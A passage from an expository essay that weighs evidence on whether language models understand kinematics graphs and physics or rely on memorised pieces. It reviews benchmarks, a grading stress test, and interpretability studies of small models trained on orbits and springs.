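A model could also combine a table with a rule by storing a curve for each kind of segment and joining the pieces. But each piece would have to start at the position and velocity where the last one ended, so the model would still need something like the two-line rule. Block mentions a hybrid machine with some stored conversations and a "bag of tricks", but accepts that tricks only postpone the explosion in size.

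The argument from size works only if the person or model cannot know which questions are coming. If an examiner always uses the same ten motions, the person or model has a reason to store ten answers, however many motions are possible. Even if someone had stored 10²⁰ of Levesque's sums, a randomly chosen list would almost certainly not be among them. Most textbook free-fall questions come from a small, familiar set.

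An evaluator also needs to know roughly how much the system can store. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* describes a test with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, each a billion bits long. A simple table of the answers would take at least 200 billion bits, so a much smaller program that gave every correct output could not contain that table. The test would not rule out a table inside a larger program.

### Whether having the rule is understanding

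If a model draws correct graphs for twenty-segment motions chosen at random, it almost certainly uses a compact rule. People can still disagree about whether having that rule is understanding or only a sign of it.

Levesque holds that the person with the pamphlet really is adding, even if they have never heard of addition and don't know that the symbols are numbers. A similar view of the graphs would be that a model understands the derivative link if it can apply it to any motion, whatever else the model lacks.

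Block's paper suggests why a compact rule might not be enough for understanding. Block imagines a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the path of every particle in their body. It reuses the same equations, so it does not need a larger table for a longer conversation. Block thinks the machine would only be computing particle paths, even if its replies matched those of someone doing philosophy, but admits that the argument for this is incomplete.

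A spreadsheet with the two formulas above could produce the right graphs for every motion in the table, yet few people would say that it understands motion. Someone who equates understanding with ability can reply that the spreadsheet has only one of the abilities involved. It cannot tell from a description of a thrown ball which acceleration to use, or recognise that a thrown ball cannot gain speed as it rises. Someone who sees the rule as only a sign of understanding would say that a system could have all those abilities and still have no concept of a moving ball.

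*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats Block's machine as the null hypothesis, the explanation that evidence must rule out. The paper concludes that ruling it out for language models depends on studying how they learn and what happens inside them. Such studies can reveal a change that might not show in a model's answers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a model that learned a form of addition by memorising examples, then developing a general method and finally discarding what it had memorised.

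## Do language models fail at reading graphs or at relating them?

A multimodal model can contradict itself about a graph because it misread the picture, even if its physics is sound. Suppose it gets a velocity plot for the ball thrown up at 20 m/s, which is a straight line from 20 m/s at launch to −20 m/s after 4 seconds. If it reads the last value as 0, it will calculate a slope of −5 m/s². Asked separately without a picture, it answers that a thrown ball accelerates at −10 m/s². The two answers conflict because the model misread a value, although it correctly took the acceleration to be the slope of the velocity graph.

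Now suppose the model reads every point correctly but calculates the acceleration at 1 second by dividing the line's height, 10, by the time, 1. It gets +10 m/s², which also conflicts with −10 m/s². Many of Beichner's students made this mistake, and a clearer picture would not have prevented it.

On the memorised-pieces view, contradictory answers are evidence that a model has not connected what it knows. That is a reasonable conclusion when the model divides height by time, but not when it misreads the end of the line. If most contradictions about graphs come from misreading, they better fit the rival view that a model can fail a test despite having the knowledge. To identify the cause, researchers can give the model the same information as text, or have it describe the graph before it answers.

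### Plots, concept inventories and textbook figures

The first widely available multimodal models were poor at reading plots. In *IsoBench*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested models on 1,887 problems in mathematics, science, algorithms and chess, presenting each one both as an image and as text. Accuracy was lower with images than with text by 14.9 percentage points for Gemini 1.0 Pro, 18.7 for GPT-4 Turbo and 28.7 for Claude 3 Opus.

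In one task, the models had to count the corners in a graph made of straight lines. GPT-4 Turbo was right 5.9% of the time from the plot and 86.7% of the time from the formula. But when it had to tell which way a curve bends, it was right more often from the plot (74.8%) than from the formula (65.6%).

Chatbots had similar trouble with kinematics graphs. Polverini and Gregorcic (2024), in *Evaluating vision-capable chatbots in interpreting kinematics graphs*, asked eight chatbots each question of a later, 26-question version of the TUG-K 30 times. Average scores ranged from 15.6% to 58.6%. ChatGPT-4o scored highest, and four chatbots scored at about the level of guessing. Gemini and Copilot both did badly, although some of their replies linked to a scan of the whole test with the correct answers marked.

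All eight chatbots scored 80% or more on one question, which asked for a strategy for solving a problem. A chatbot can choose a strategy without reading values from a graph. Beichner's students were also better at naming a method than using it, so the pattern alone does not show that trouble reading the images caused the chatbots' errors.

Scores have risen since then. In *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks*, Polverini and Gregorcic (2025) tested 15 models in mid-2025 on 102 questions from four concept inventories, including the TUG-K. All but two questions required interpreting an image. Overall scores ranged from 21% to about 76%, but they combine kinematics with electromagnetism, optics and quantum mechanics, so they are not directly comparable with the 58.6% from a year earlier.

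Bralin and Rebello (2026), in *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini 1,203 problems from a standard university textbook, five times each. The model solved 96% of the text-only problems and 79% of those with images. In the chapter on motion along a straight line, it solved all 25 text-only problems every time but averaged 46% on the 10 with images.

That looks like a reading failure, but the problems with images were different from the text problems and may have been harder. Ten problems are also too few for a precise estimate, and the gap varied widely by topic. In the chapter on gravitation, o4-mini scored 99% on text and 100% with images, while in one chapter on waves it scored 93% and 17%. Bralin and Rebello left out problems that asked for a sketch because the textbook prints no answers to them, so o4-mini never had to draw a graph, the task the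 students in Valparaíso found hard.

### One question in two notations

A fairer comparison keeps the question the same and changes only the notation. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) does this with 3,200 multiple-choice questions in four subjects that have a standard notation in both text and pictures. The subjects are chess, molecules, sheet music and networks of points joined by lines. A chess position, for example, can be shown as a picture of the board or written as a line of letters and numbers.

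Tang and colleagues tested 21 models. GPT-5 scored 80.4% on the text versions of the questions and 63.2% on the image versions, and it chose the same option in both versions 62.7% of the time. For most models, agreement between versions was not far above what their accuracy alone would produce.

GPT-5's results differed greatly between subjects:

| Subject | Text | Image | Text and image together |
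|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0% | 74.6% | 73.4% |
| Chemistry | 91.0% | 75.8% | 93.3% |
| Music | 80.6% | 34.3% | 76.4% |
| Networks | 79.1% | 68.4% | 99.9% |

Music accounts for about two-thirds of the overall gap between text and images. GPT-5's score with sheet music was not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but it answered four-fifths of the same questions correctly from text, so it evidently had most of the musical knowledge they required. In chess, it did slightly better with images than with text.

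On the network questions, GPT-5 made errors on about 21% from text alone and 32% from images alone, but almost none when it had both. It could clearly do the reasoning, so its errors with a single notation probably came from misreading that notation. However, none of the Claude models tested gained from having both notations, so combining them does not reliably repair a misreading.

Tang and colleagues trace the errors to two causes. The first affects text, where a model can divide a specialised notation into tokens that do not match its units of meaning. Chemists write molecules as strings in which brackets mark branches or charged atoms, and a model may join a bracket to a neighbouring symbol in one token. In chess notation, "PP" stands for two pawns side by side, but a model may treat it as a single unit.

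The second cause affects images, which models process as small square patches. When the edge of a patch fell near the point where two lines of a network crossed, models made serious mistakes about which points those lines joined. Changing the resolution, removing the colour or turning the image upside down changed accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points.

The evidence for the first cause is weaker. When Tang and colleagues forced Qwen2.5-VL-72B to split chess notation symbol by symbol, its accuracy went from 54.2% to 54.0%. They suggest that the better splits did not help because the model had never trained on them. They may be right, but the experiment does not confirm that bad splits caused the errors.

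SEAM supports the view that a capable model can contradict itself because of how it reads its input. It also shows that models can misread symbols as well as pictures, so text is not an error-free standard. But the two versions of each question give the same information in different formats and have the same answer, so a high score would not show that a model can derive an acceleration graph from a velocity graph.

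### Physics concepts drawn on a grid

Models fail some tests even when they do not have to process an image. *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) introduces *PhysiCo*, a test of 52 concepts from school physics, such as gravity, inertia and buoyancy. "Stochastic parrot" is a nickname for a system that repeats words without understanding them.

The models did well on verbal tasks. Given an encyclopaedia definition with the concept's name hidden, GPT-3.5 picked the right concept 97.3% of the time and GPT-4 95.0%. Human judges found no factual errors in the descriptions the models wrote of the concepts.

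In the harder task, each question has three pairs of grids made of coloured cells. The second grid in each pair shows the first after a change, such as an apple falling from a tree. The model has to choose which of four concepts the pairs illustrate. The researchers drew one set of grids to show core features of a concept, and took another from an existing puzzle collection because the patterns reminded them of physics.

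| Who answered | Core features | Looser associations |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o, grids as images | 45.2% | 36.5% |
| o1, grids as images | 42.5% | 34.5% |
| o3-mini, grids as numbers | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, grids as numbers | 29.5% | 55.0% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 received the grids as rows of numbers, so their errors cannot come from misreading pictures. The results appear to fit the memorised-pieces view, because the models could define a concept but often failed to recognise it in another form.

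The models might have struggled only because grids are an unusual way to present physics. The researchers checked this in several ways:

- They asked GPT-4o to describe the objects in 60 pairs of grids and say what had changed. Its descriptions were correct 86.7% of the time.
- They had GPT-4o describe the grids before choosing a concept. On a development set of core questions, its accuracy was 50.7%, compared with 52.3% without the description.
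- They showed GPT-4 worked examples from other concepts. Its accuracy on those core questions fell from 41.3% to 39.5% with three examples and to 32.8% with nine.
- They trained two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on large numbers of grids. Neither improved noticeably.

The descriptions are the most informative check, but each question has three pairs. If GPT-4o reads each pair correctly 86.7% of the time, it will read all three correctly only about 65% of the time. If it always answered correctly in those cases and guessed in the rest, it would score about 74%, well below people's score on the core questions but well above its actual score. On this rough estimate, misreading could account for a good part of the gap between GPT-4o and people, but not all of it.

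The training check adds little evidence. Both small models did no better than guessing before or after the extra training, so they may have been too weak to benefit from practice with any format.

A model can also fail to name the concept and still understand it. DeepSeek-R1 tended to look for an exact rule that would turn the first grid into the second. Such rules exist in the puzzle collection, but many of the core drawings only illustrate an idea, so the model may have misunderstood the task. In a sample of the looser associations, people thought about 10% of the questions had no fitting option among the four.

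PhysiCo therefore provides some evidence that models can fail to relate representations they have read correctly. But it tests analogies between a pattern and a concept, and a model that is poor at these could still be good at finding slopes.

### What a model describes, works out and chooses

The most direct evidence on physics diagrams comes from researchers who marked the models' answers and also read their explanations. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) reports their results on a test of 21 questions, many with hand-drawn illustrations, about how motion looks to different observers, such as someone on a moving boat or in a falling container. The test was not public at the time, so the models could not have memorised its questions, although the physics is standard textbook material.

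Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave each question 30 times to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, producing 1,890 responses. They prompted the models to describe the picture, reason through the physics and then choose an option. For every response, they judged whether the description was correct, whether the physics was correct, and whether the chosen option followed from the reasoning.

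Judging the physics separately from the description matters most for this question, because a model that misdescribes a picture but reasons correctly from its description gets credit for the physics. Two researchers independently judged 180 responses and agreed on 538 of 540 decisions, but only one of them judged the remaining responses.

| Model or group | Average score | Questions always right | Questions right less than half the time |
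|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 73.3% | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 84.9% | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 85.9% | 11 | 2 |
| 267 physics students | 61.5% | – | – |

The main comparison was uneven because both Gemini models used extended reasoning and GPT-5.2 did not. OpenAI does not let users set the temperature while reasoning is on, and Tufino and colleagues wanted the same temperature as in earlier studies. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 came close to Gemini 3 Pro.

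In one question, misreading the picture can lead to a wrong answer even when the physics is sound. A drone flies at right angles to a boat's course, and the question asks about the drone's speed as seen from the boat. That speed must be greater than the drone's speed over the water, whatever the speeds of the drone and boat, so the question can be answered without numbers. For example, if the drone flies at 3 m/s and the boat moves at 4 m/s, the drone's speed seen from the boat is 5 m/s.

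About 84% of students got this right, but GPT-5.2 with reasoning off got it wrong all 30 times. Each time, it chose the option in which the answer depends on the actual speeds. The drawing shows the drone's path in perspective, and the model misread the path as slanting along the boat's direction. For a path slanted that way, the answer can depend on the speeds, so the researchers marked the physics as correct in all 30 responses and judged that the model's choice followed from it.

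Visual errors were the most common kind for every model, and the only kind for Gemini 3 Flash. Of GPT-5.2's 168 wrong answers with reasoning off, 114 came from four questions on which visual errors dominated. That supports the hidden-knowledge view for about two-thirds of these wrong answers.

GPT-5.2 also made mistakes that a better description of the picture would not have fixed. In one question, an observer on an accelerating train watches an apple fall from a tree. In one response, GPT-5.2 correctly explained that the observer sees the apple move in a straight line, but then chose a parabola because the apple was a projectile. The memorised-pieces view would predict this kind of mistake, in which a familiar association overrides a conclusion the model has just worked out.

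Another question is how a pendulum on a rigid rod moves while the whole apparatus is in free fall. GPT-5.2 chose the correct answer, a circle at constant speed, in 18 of 30 runs. In the other 12, it argued that the pendulum would move in a straight line and then chose a parabola as the closest option. The picture was the same each time, and GPT-5.2 described it correctly, so these 12 responses contain both a physics error and a contradiction.

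Turning on reasoning gives another way to separate the causes, since extra working should help more with faulty physics than with a misread drawing:

| Question | Main error with reasoning off | Reasoning off | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum in free fall | Physics | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Orbital motion | Physics | 43% | 97% | 93% |
| Drone and boat | Visual | 0% | near 0% | near 0% |
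| Water on a frictionless slope | Visual | 7% | 60% | 90% |
| Question 20 | Visual | 10% | 63% | 50% |

The physics errors nearly disappeared, which suggests that GPT-5.2 had the knowledge to avoid them but did not always use it without extra steps. Tufino and colleagues conclude that reasoning cannot make up for a misread picture. The drone question fits that conclusion, but the question about water on a slope does not. They explain its improvement as the removal of faulty physics, although their own coding had put its errors down mainly to vision. Extra reasoning may sometimes lead a model to look at a picture again and correct its description. (In a few responses to another question, GPT-5.2 did correct its description partway through, even with reasoning off.)

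Marking only final answers can also miss misreadings. On the frictionless-slope question, Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of 30 responses and Gemini 3 Pro in 25, but both chose the right option every time. They had misread one of the wrong options, so the mistake did not affect their answers.

Some failures came from the wording of the questions. One question in the English translation referred to a reference frame "comoving" with an object, and GPT-5.2 answered it correctly in only one of 30 runs. The model had taken "comoving" to mean that the frame matches the object's velocity only at one instant. When the researchers replaced the word with "attached", which is closer to the Italian original, the model answered correctly in 80% of runs. The 73% average uses the new wording. With the old wording, it would have been about 70%.

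When the models were wrong, they tended to repeat the same wrong option, while students' wrong answers were more spread out. This difference is partly a result of the method, because the students' figures combine single answers from 267 people, while a model's figures come from asking one system 30 times. Individual students might also have repeated their mistakes if they had retaken the test. A model may repeat an answer because it holds a stable wrong idea, but the drone question shows that it can also do so because it misreads the same drawing in the same way.

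The models' most common wrong answers often differed from the students'. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 made errors on 11 questions, and its most common wrong answer matched the students' on only 4 of them and on none of the 5 it got wrong most often. The concept inventory therefore seems not to meet Mancoridis and colleagues' condition for a valid exam, that models misunderstand things in the same ways as people. But the comparison is rough, because the students took the test in Italian and on paper.

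The researchers judged written explanations, which may not reflect how a model produced its answer. Asking for a description first may also have changed the results, either by committing a model to an early mistake or by making it attend more closely to the picture. Google withdrew the version of Gemini 3 Pro used in this test less than four months after releasing it.

### Full marks for a broken graph

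Misreading can also make a graph seem to fit a motion when it does not. In *Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant*, Zammel, Soares and colleagues (2026) had two OpenAI models grade computer-generated kinematics graphs as if they were students' answers. GPT-5.1 graded 1,196 distorted versions of correct graphs. GPT-6 Astra graded 6,000 images from sequences that gradually turned the answer to one exercise into the answer to another.

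One exercise is to graph the velocity of a car that goes forward, stops for a few seconds and then goes backward. The line should start above zero, stay at zero during the stop and then go below zero. The marking scheme gives 3 points for the forward motion, 4 for the stop and 3 for the backward motion.

GPT-5.1 gave 10 out of 10 to a badly damaged version of this graph. The line was in pieces and seemed to branch, which would give the car two velocities at the same time. GPT-5.1 justified the 4 points for stopping by reporting a flat stretch on the line v = 0, but the distorted axes did not clearly show where zero was. A flat stretch on a velocity graph means constant velocity, and the car has stopped only if that velocity is zero.

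The explanation matched the exercise better than it matched the image. GPT-5.1 had the text of the exercise and the marking scheme, so it could have described the expected graph without reading the damaged one carefully. A model that checks its own graphs might make the same mistake and mark them as consistent because correct graphs would be.

GPT-5.1 did not give full marks automatically. It gave the 300 graphs in this exercise an average of 8.16 out of 10, and at least 16 of them less than 6. Its instructions also ruled out partial credit within each part of the marking scheme, so it could not take off a point for an unclear axis.

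Some of GPT-6 Astra's grading showed a good grasp of how the graphs work. For the same journey, it graded a position graph that rose to a narrow peak and then fell. It withheld the 4 points for stopping because the car's velocity was zero only for an instant at the peak.

GPT-6 Astra was also right about a velocity graph that sloped downwards at the end but stayed above zero. It gave no points for backward motion, explaining that a negative slope on a velocity graph does not mean the car is reversing. The image was an early step in a sequence that began with the correct *position* graph for the journey, so accepting it would have been close to the mistake of the students who expected position and velocity graphs to look alike.

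These cases cannot show that GPT-6 Astra is a better grader than GPT-5.1, because the two models marked different images under different instructions. In an informal follow-up, Zammel and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to discuss the broken graph. It noted the unclear zero line, but mentioned the broken and branching traces only after the researchers pointed them out.

The cases are also weak evidence of how often either model makes mistakes. Zammel and colleagues chose the broken graph because they thought it was worth examining, although they picked some of the others at random. They did not compare all the scores with marks from human graders, and they do not claim that the generated images resemble students' drawings. GPT-6 Astra graded each image in the second experiment only once, so we don't know whether it would give the same marks again.

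### The missing free-fall test

None of these studies tests whether a model's separate answers about the position, velocity and acceleration of one motion are consistent with each other. The TUG-K's questions about matching one graph to another come closest, but Polverini and Gregorcic scored each question on its own. None of the studies reports a TUG-K score for a model released after mid-2025, so the early results on kinematics graphs are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

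The existing evidence suggests how to run the missing test. Each motion should appear both as a plot and as a table of numbers, and the model should state the values it is using before it answers. If a model gives a positive acceleration for the thrown ball from the velocity plot, but −10 m/s² from a table of the velocities 20, 10, 0, −10 and −20, it probably misread the plot. If it gives a positive acceleration in both cases and has stated the numbers correctly, it has failed to relate velocity to acceleration.

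## Do language models hold up on physics they have not seen?

If a model produces three matching graphs from memory, as the third view allows, it should fail on motions that were not in its training data, while a model that has learned how the graphs are related should not. Tufino and colleagues' unpublished questions about relative motion were a step towards such a test, but the physics was standard, and research problems are a stronger test.

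### Fifty unpublished calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research-level problems collected from specialists across theoretical physics. The answers were unpublished, and a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. Five agents, which are language models with software that lets them run programs and use other tools, tried each problem once with web search and once without.

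| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The researchers had first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When the experts rechecked those problems, they found errors in their own solutions and none in the model's. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the model's correct answers there, since a model trained on the experts' solutions would probably have repeated their errors. Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out leaks on other problems, because some experts had used AI tools to work out their answers.

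GPT-6 Astra is therefore very unlikely to have memorized most of these final answers, but it may have memorized much of the method for reaching them. Many of the experts took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed part of it. For example, one paper studies a kind of black hole in five dimensions, and the problem based on it uses four. A solver has to find or remember the equations, adapt them to four dimensions and solve the new ones numerically.

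Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake on another problem, using the starting values from a related paper instead of those in the question. Without web search, it used the right values. A model can make mistakes like these by copying from a page it has just looked up, even though they look like recall.

Web search made little difference to most scores. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, since many problems need detailed formulas that the questions don't supply. A model could therefore score high while relying heavily on memory. GPT-6 Astra seems to have remembered formulas and used them to derive new results, which counts as understanding those formulas under the working definition.

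The scores provide much less evidence about links between representations, because Chandra and colleagues marked only the final answer. A model could have got the number right and then drawn a graph that contradicted it. The problem GPT-6 Astra missed with web search comes closest to a change of representation. The agents were given a curve and had to find a differential equation (one that relates a quantity to its rate of change) that would produce it, and none of the five succeeded. One problem is little evidence, though, and the intended solution to this one fits the wording of the question only loosely.

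### When the conditions change

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, compared familiar and altered physics more directly. They gave models 63 problems that asked for derivations of published results, and 43 that changed an assumption in a published study and asked what followed. A problem counted as solved only if every part was right. For four of the five models, the shares solved without tools were:

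| Model | Published results | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 74% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 65% | 56% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 33% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 52% | 19% |

Qwen3.7-Max's drop would be expected if it relied on derivations it had already seen, but the two sets of problems are not matched. The altered problems usually have five parts and the others four, so a model has more chances to get a part wrong and lose credit for the whole problem. When each part was marked separately, DeepSeek v4 Pro fell only from 87% to 83%. GLM-5.2 fell from 82% to 59%, partly because it gave no final answer to six of the altered problems.

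GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the altered problems, so recall of published derivations cannot explain its score on them. As with the 50 calculations, only some models do well under new conditions.

Zhang and colleagues also let the models use tools on the altered problems. Across all five models, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors stayed about the same. Many of the original failures were thus calculation slips that the hidden-knowledge view can explain, but the conceptual errors need another explanation.

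### Rewording and material seen in training

If the memorised-pieces view is right and a model has tied its answers to the wording it was trained on, rewording should lower its accuracy more on questions it has seen than on questions it has not. The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* tested the indirect wording described earlier and also paraphrases of 100 questions from a broad multiple-choice exam, none of them about physics. Average accuracy over six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on the paraphrases, and Qwen3-235B's fell from 83.3% to 69.8%. GPT-4o's rose from 58.8% to 67.7%, perhaps partly because it had written the paraphrases itself. With 100 questions, a change of several points could be chance.

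The researchers also tested for memorisation by hiding a word or a wrong answer option in each of 513 questions from the same exam and asking the model to supply it. By this measure, GPT-4o had memorised 72.9% of the questions and Qwen3-235B 73.7%, yet their results moved in opposite directions when the wording changed. The measure is loose, because a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

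The paper's claim that the subjects most exposed online were also the most sensitive to rewording does not fit its results for mathematics. The web search found science and mathematics questions online most often, but mathematics lost only 5.1 points when the wording became indirect. Law and ethics lost the most, at 19.8 points each. The exact figures are uncertain because two tables give different averages for the original questions, 61.5% and 66.0%.

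For a cleaner comparison, researchers need a model whose training data they can inspect. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (*Causal Understanding by LLMs*, 2025) used six models trained on a public collection of text that includes medical abstracts, and a seventh, Qwen-7B, that was not trained on it. They took sentences from abstracts in the collection and from abstracts published later, and asked the models whether each sentence claimed a cause, a possible cause, a correlation or no relationship.

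The six models' accuracy on the older sentences was within 1.5 percentage points of their accuracy on the newer ones, and they scored nearly the same on original sentences and paraphrases. These results are only weak evidence that familiarity makes no difference, because most of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so rewording could not have lowered their accuracy much. A sentence can also be in the training data without being memorised, as Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment with repeated copies showed.

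The Pythia models were less certain when the wording changed, but no less accurate. They spread their probabilities more evenly over the options when given a paraphrase.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, looked for a similar effect inside ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes separated plain true statements from false ones with a score of at least 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The researchers then added typing errors, rearranged the word order or translated the statements into French and Spanish. The lower the probability the model assigned to the new text, the worse the probes did.

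Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so the decline does not come from using an old probe on unfamiliar text. The decline also appeared when they kept only exam questions the model had answered correctly. If the model's knowledge had been intact and only its answers had got worse, the internal signal should have remained. However, a probe can miss information stored in a form it cannot read, so the model may still have had some of the knowledge.

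A model could therefore contradict itself across two wordings because one of them is unfamiliar. None of these studies shows that contradictions are more common on memorised material, and none tests physics answers linked by slope or area.

### A model that predicts orbits but not forces

The nearest experiment to the derivative link uses planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model received the positions of the star and planets at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

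Accurate positions carry information about acceleration. The ball thrown up at 20 m/s is at 0, 15 and 20 metres after 0, 1 and 2 seconds. It climbs 15 metres in the first second and 5 in the next, so its velocity has changed by −10 m/s in one second. For three positions separated by a short time step Δt, the general rule is:

acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

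For the ball's heights, this gives (20 − 30 + 0) / 1² = −10 m/s². Force is mass times acceleration, so someone who can predict a planet's next position has nearly everything needed to find the direction of the force on it and how that force changes around the orbit.

Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to predict this force, giving it the true value at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system. It predicted the force poorly at the remaining points. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a formula that fit its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. When the program instead used predictions from a simple method that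 received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the right law every time.

Here the positions were right and the force was wrong, the reverse of the pattern in Valparaíso, where students drew the right acceleration but the wrong position.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. But two of the five formulas look more like a failed search for any law than an alternative to Newton's. Both take the cosine of a cosine, which always lies between 0.54 and 1, while the true forces in such systems differ by factors of thousands.

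A planet's path also gives almost no information about its mass, for the same reason that heavy and light objects fall alike. The researchers allowed for this in the solar system test by scaling the forces within each orbit so that the planet's mass cancelled out. In the larger test, they included two true force values from every orbit on which they later tested the model. The missing masses therefore do not easily explain the model's failure.

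### Later work on the orbit model

At least two follow-ups from 2026 trace part of the problem to the way the model was built. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. At the start of training, the model therefore represented neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones. When Liu and colleagues probed the trained model's representations of the bins, they could recover the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Such imprecise coordinates make it hard for a model to work out distances, and so to learn a law that depends on them.

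Liu and colleagues trained new models on numerical coordinates, adding some noise to make the models more stable, and varied how many past positions each model could use. A model with only two past positions had to predict the next one from the last step and the acceleration, as in the formula above. Probes could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 past positions, the R² for force was about 0.9, but probes could read the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998.

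The model with the longer history also made better predictions. It seems to have fitted an ellipse and followed it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done, while the other model used something closer to Newton's forces. "Planets move in ellipses" is a general rule that works for orbits outside the training data, so Liu and colleagues go too far when they liken the ellipse method to memorising that data. A better criticism is that an ellipse alone does not give the force. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is speculation whether the force-based models would do better in quite different situations.

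Their task was also easier than the original because every orbit was around a star of the same mass, so the force per unit of mass depended only on position. They read the force out with probes, whereas Vafa and colleagues trained their model to produce it.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, repeated the force training with 25 true force values for each orbit. They scored how well the predicted force arrows matched the true ones in direction, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for arrows at right angles. A model much like the original averaged 0.337, and a second model averaged 0.544. The second model gave each planet's position relative to its star and had extra training in how its internal state should change as the planet moved.

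So changes that contained no information about force made force easier to learn. But 0.544 is still a low score for a force that always points straight at the star. The result also comes from a single training run and the best of nine designs, so a repeat would probably give a somewhat weaker result.

### How a small model computes an oscillation

A mass on a spring gave a more encouraging result. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 tiny transformers to predict the motion of such a mass without friction. If the mass is at position x with velocity v, then one time step later:

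new position = x·cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω)·sin(ωΔt)

new velocity = v·cos(ωΔt) − ωx·sin(ωΔt)

Here ω measures how fast the spring oscillates. A mass released from rest 1 metre from the centre starts with x = 1 and v = 0. After a quarter of a cycle, the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so the mass is at the centre and its velocity is −ω. For a given spring and time step, the calculation needs only four multipliers.

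Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether the transformers used these multipliers or one of two approximate methods. Probes detected the multipliers more clearly than the quantities used in the other methods. They then replaced part of each model's internal activity with a version rebuilt from the multipliers alone. Eighteen of the 25 models still predicted better than guessing the average, compared with 11 when the replacement came from either of the other methods.

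Replacement gives better evidence than a probe alone, because a probe may detect information the model doesn't use in its answer, while replacement tests whether the model can work from that information. The models also predicted the motion of springs that oscillated faster or slower than any in training, as one would expect if they had learned a rule. But when the researchers added friction, the evidence for the multipliers became much weaker.

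The spring and orbit results are compatible, because a model can have a compact rule for the task it trained on and still fail when asked for a new quantity. Kantamneni and colleagues examined how the spring models did their training task and did not ask them for an acceleration, while Vafa and colleagues asked for a new quantity. The spring models also received both position and velocity, so they did not have to work out one from the other. Their rule multiplies the current values by fixed numbers, whereas gravity changes with distance.

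### From small models to deployed ones

The orbit model had 109 million parameters, and its training data contained no text about gravity. A deployed language model has been trained on many statements of Newton's law and can use the law as a starting point. The orbit experiment is therefore evidence about what a model learns from predicting positions. It cannot show that GPT-6 Astra would fail to derive an acceleration graph from a position graph.

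Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the test on three models deployed at the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and asked for the rest. Most predictions were poor. Within one orbit, the force times the squared distance is constant, so a model that recognised the law could have calculated every missing force from one known value.

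However, the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and did not say that they were forces. The models had to recognise the law and then apply it 450 times in a written answer, and a failure at either step would look the same. Finding an unnamed rule in data is also more like the one problem GPT-6 Astra missed than the 49 it solved. All three models date from the first half of 2025, so their results are weak evidence of what models can do at the end of 2026.

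When researchers study a small model, they know its training data and can test the effect of changing its internal activity, but the model does only one task and does not use language. They can give a deployed language model almost any physics problem, but they usually see only its answers and whatever working it writes down.

### Signs of memory inside a model

If memorised material left a recognisable mark inside a model, researchers could look for it when the model's answers were ambiguous. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, found something like this for text that models can recite, such as the opening of a standard software licence. They trained probes to distinguish a model's internal activity on memorised passages from its activity on close paraphrases, then tested the probes on other memorised passages.

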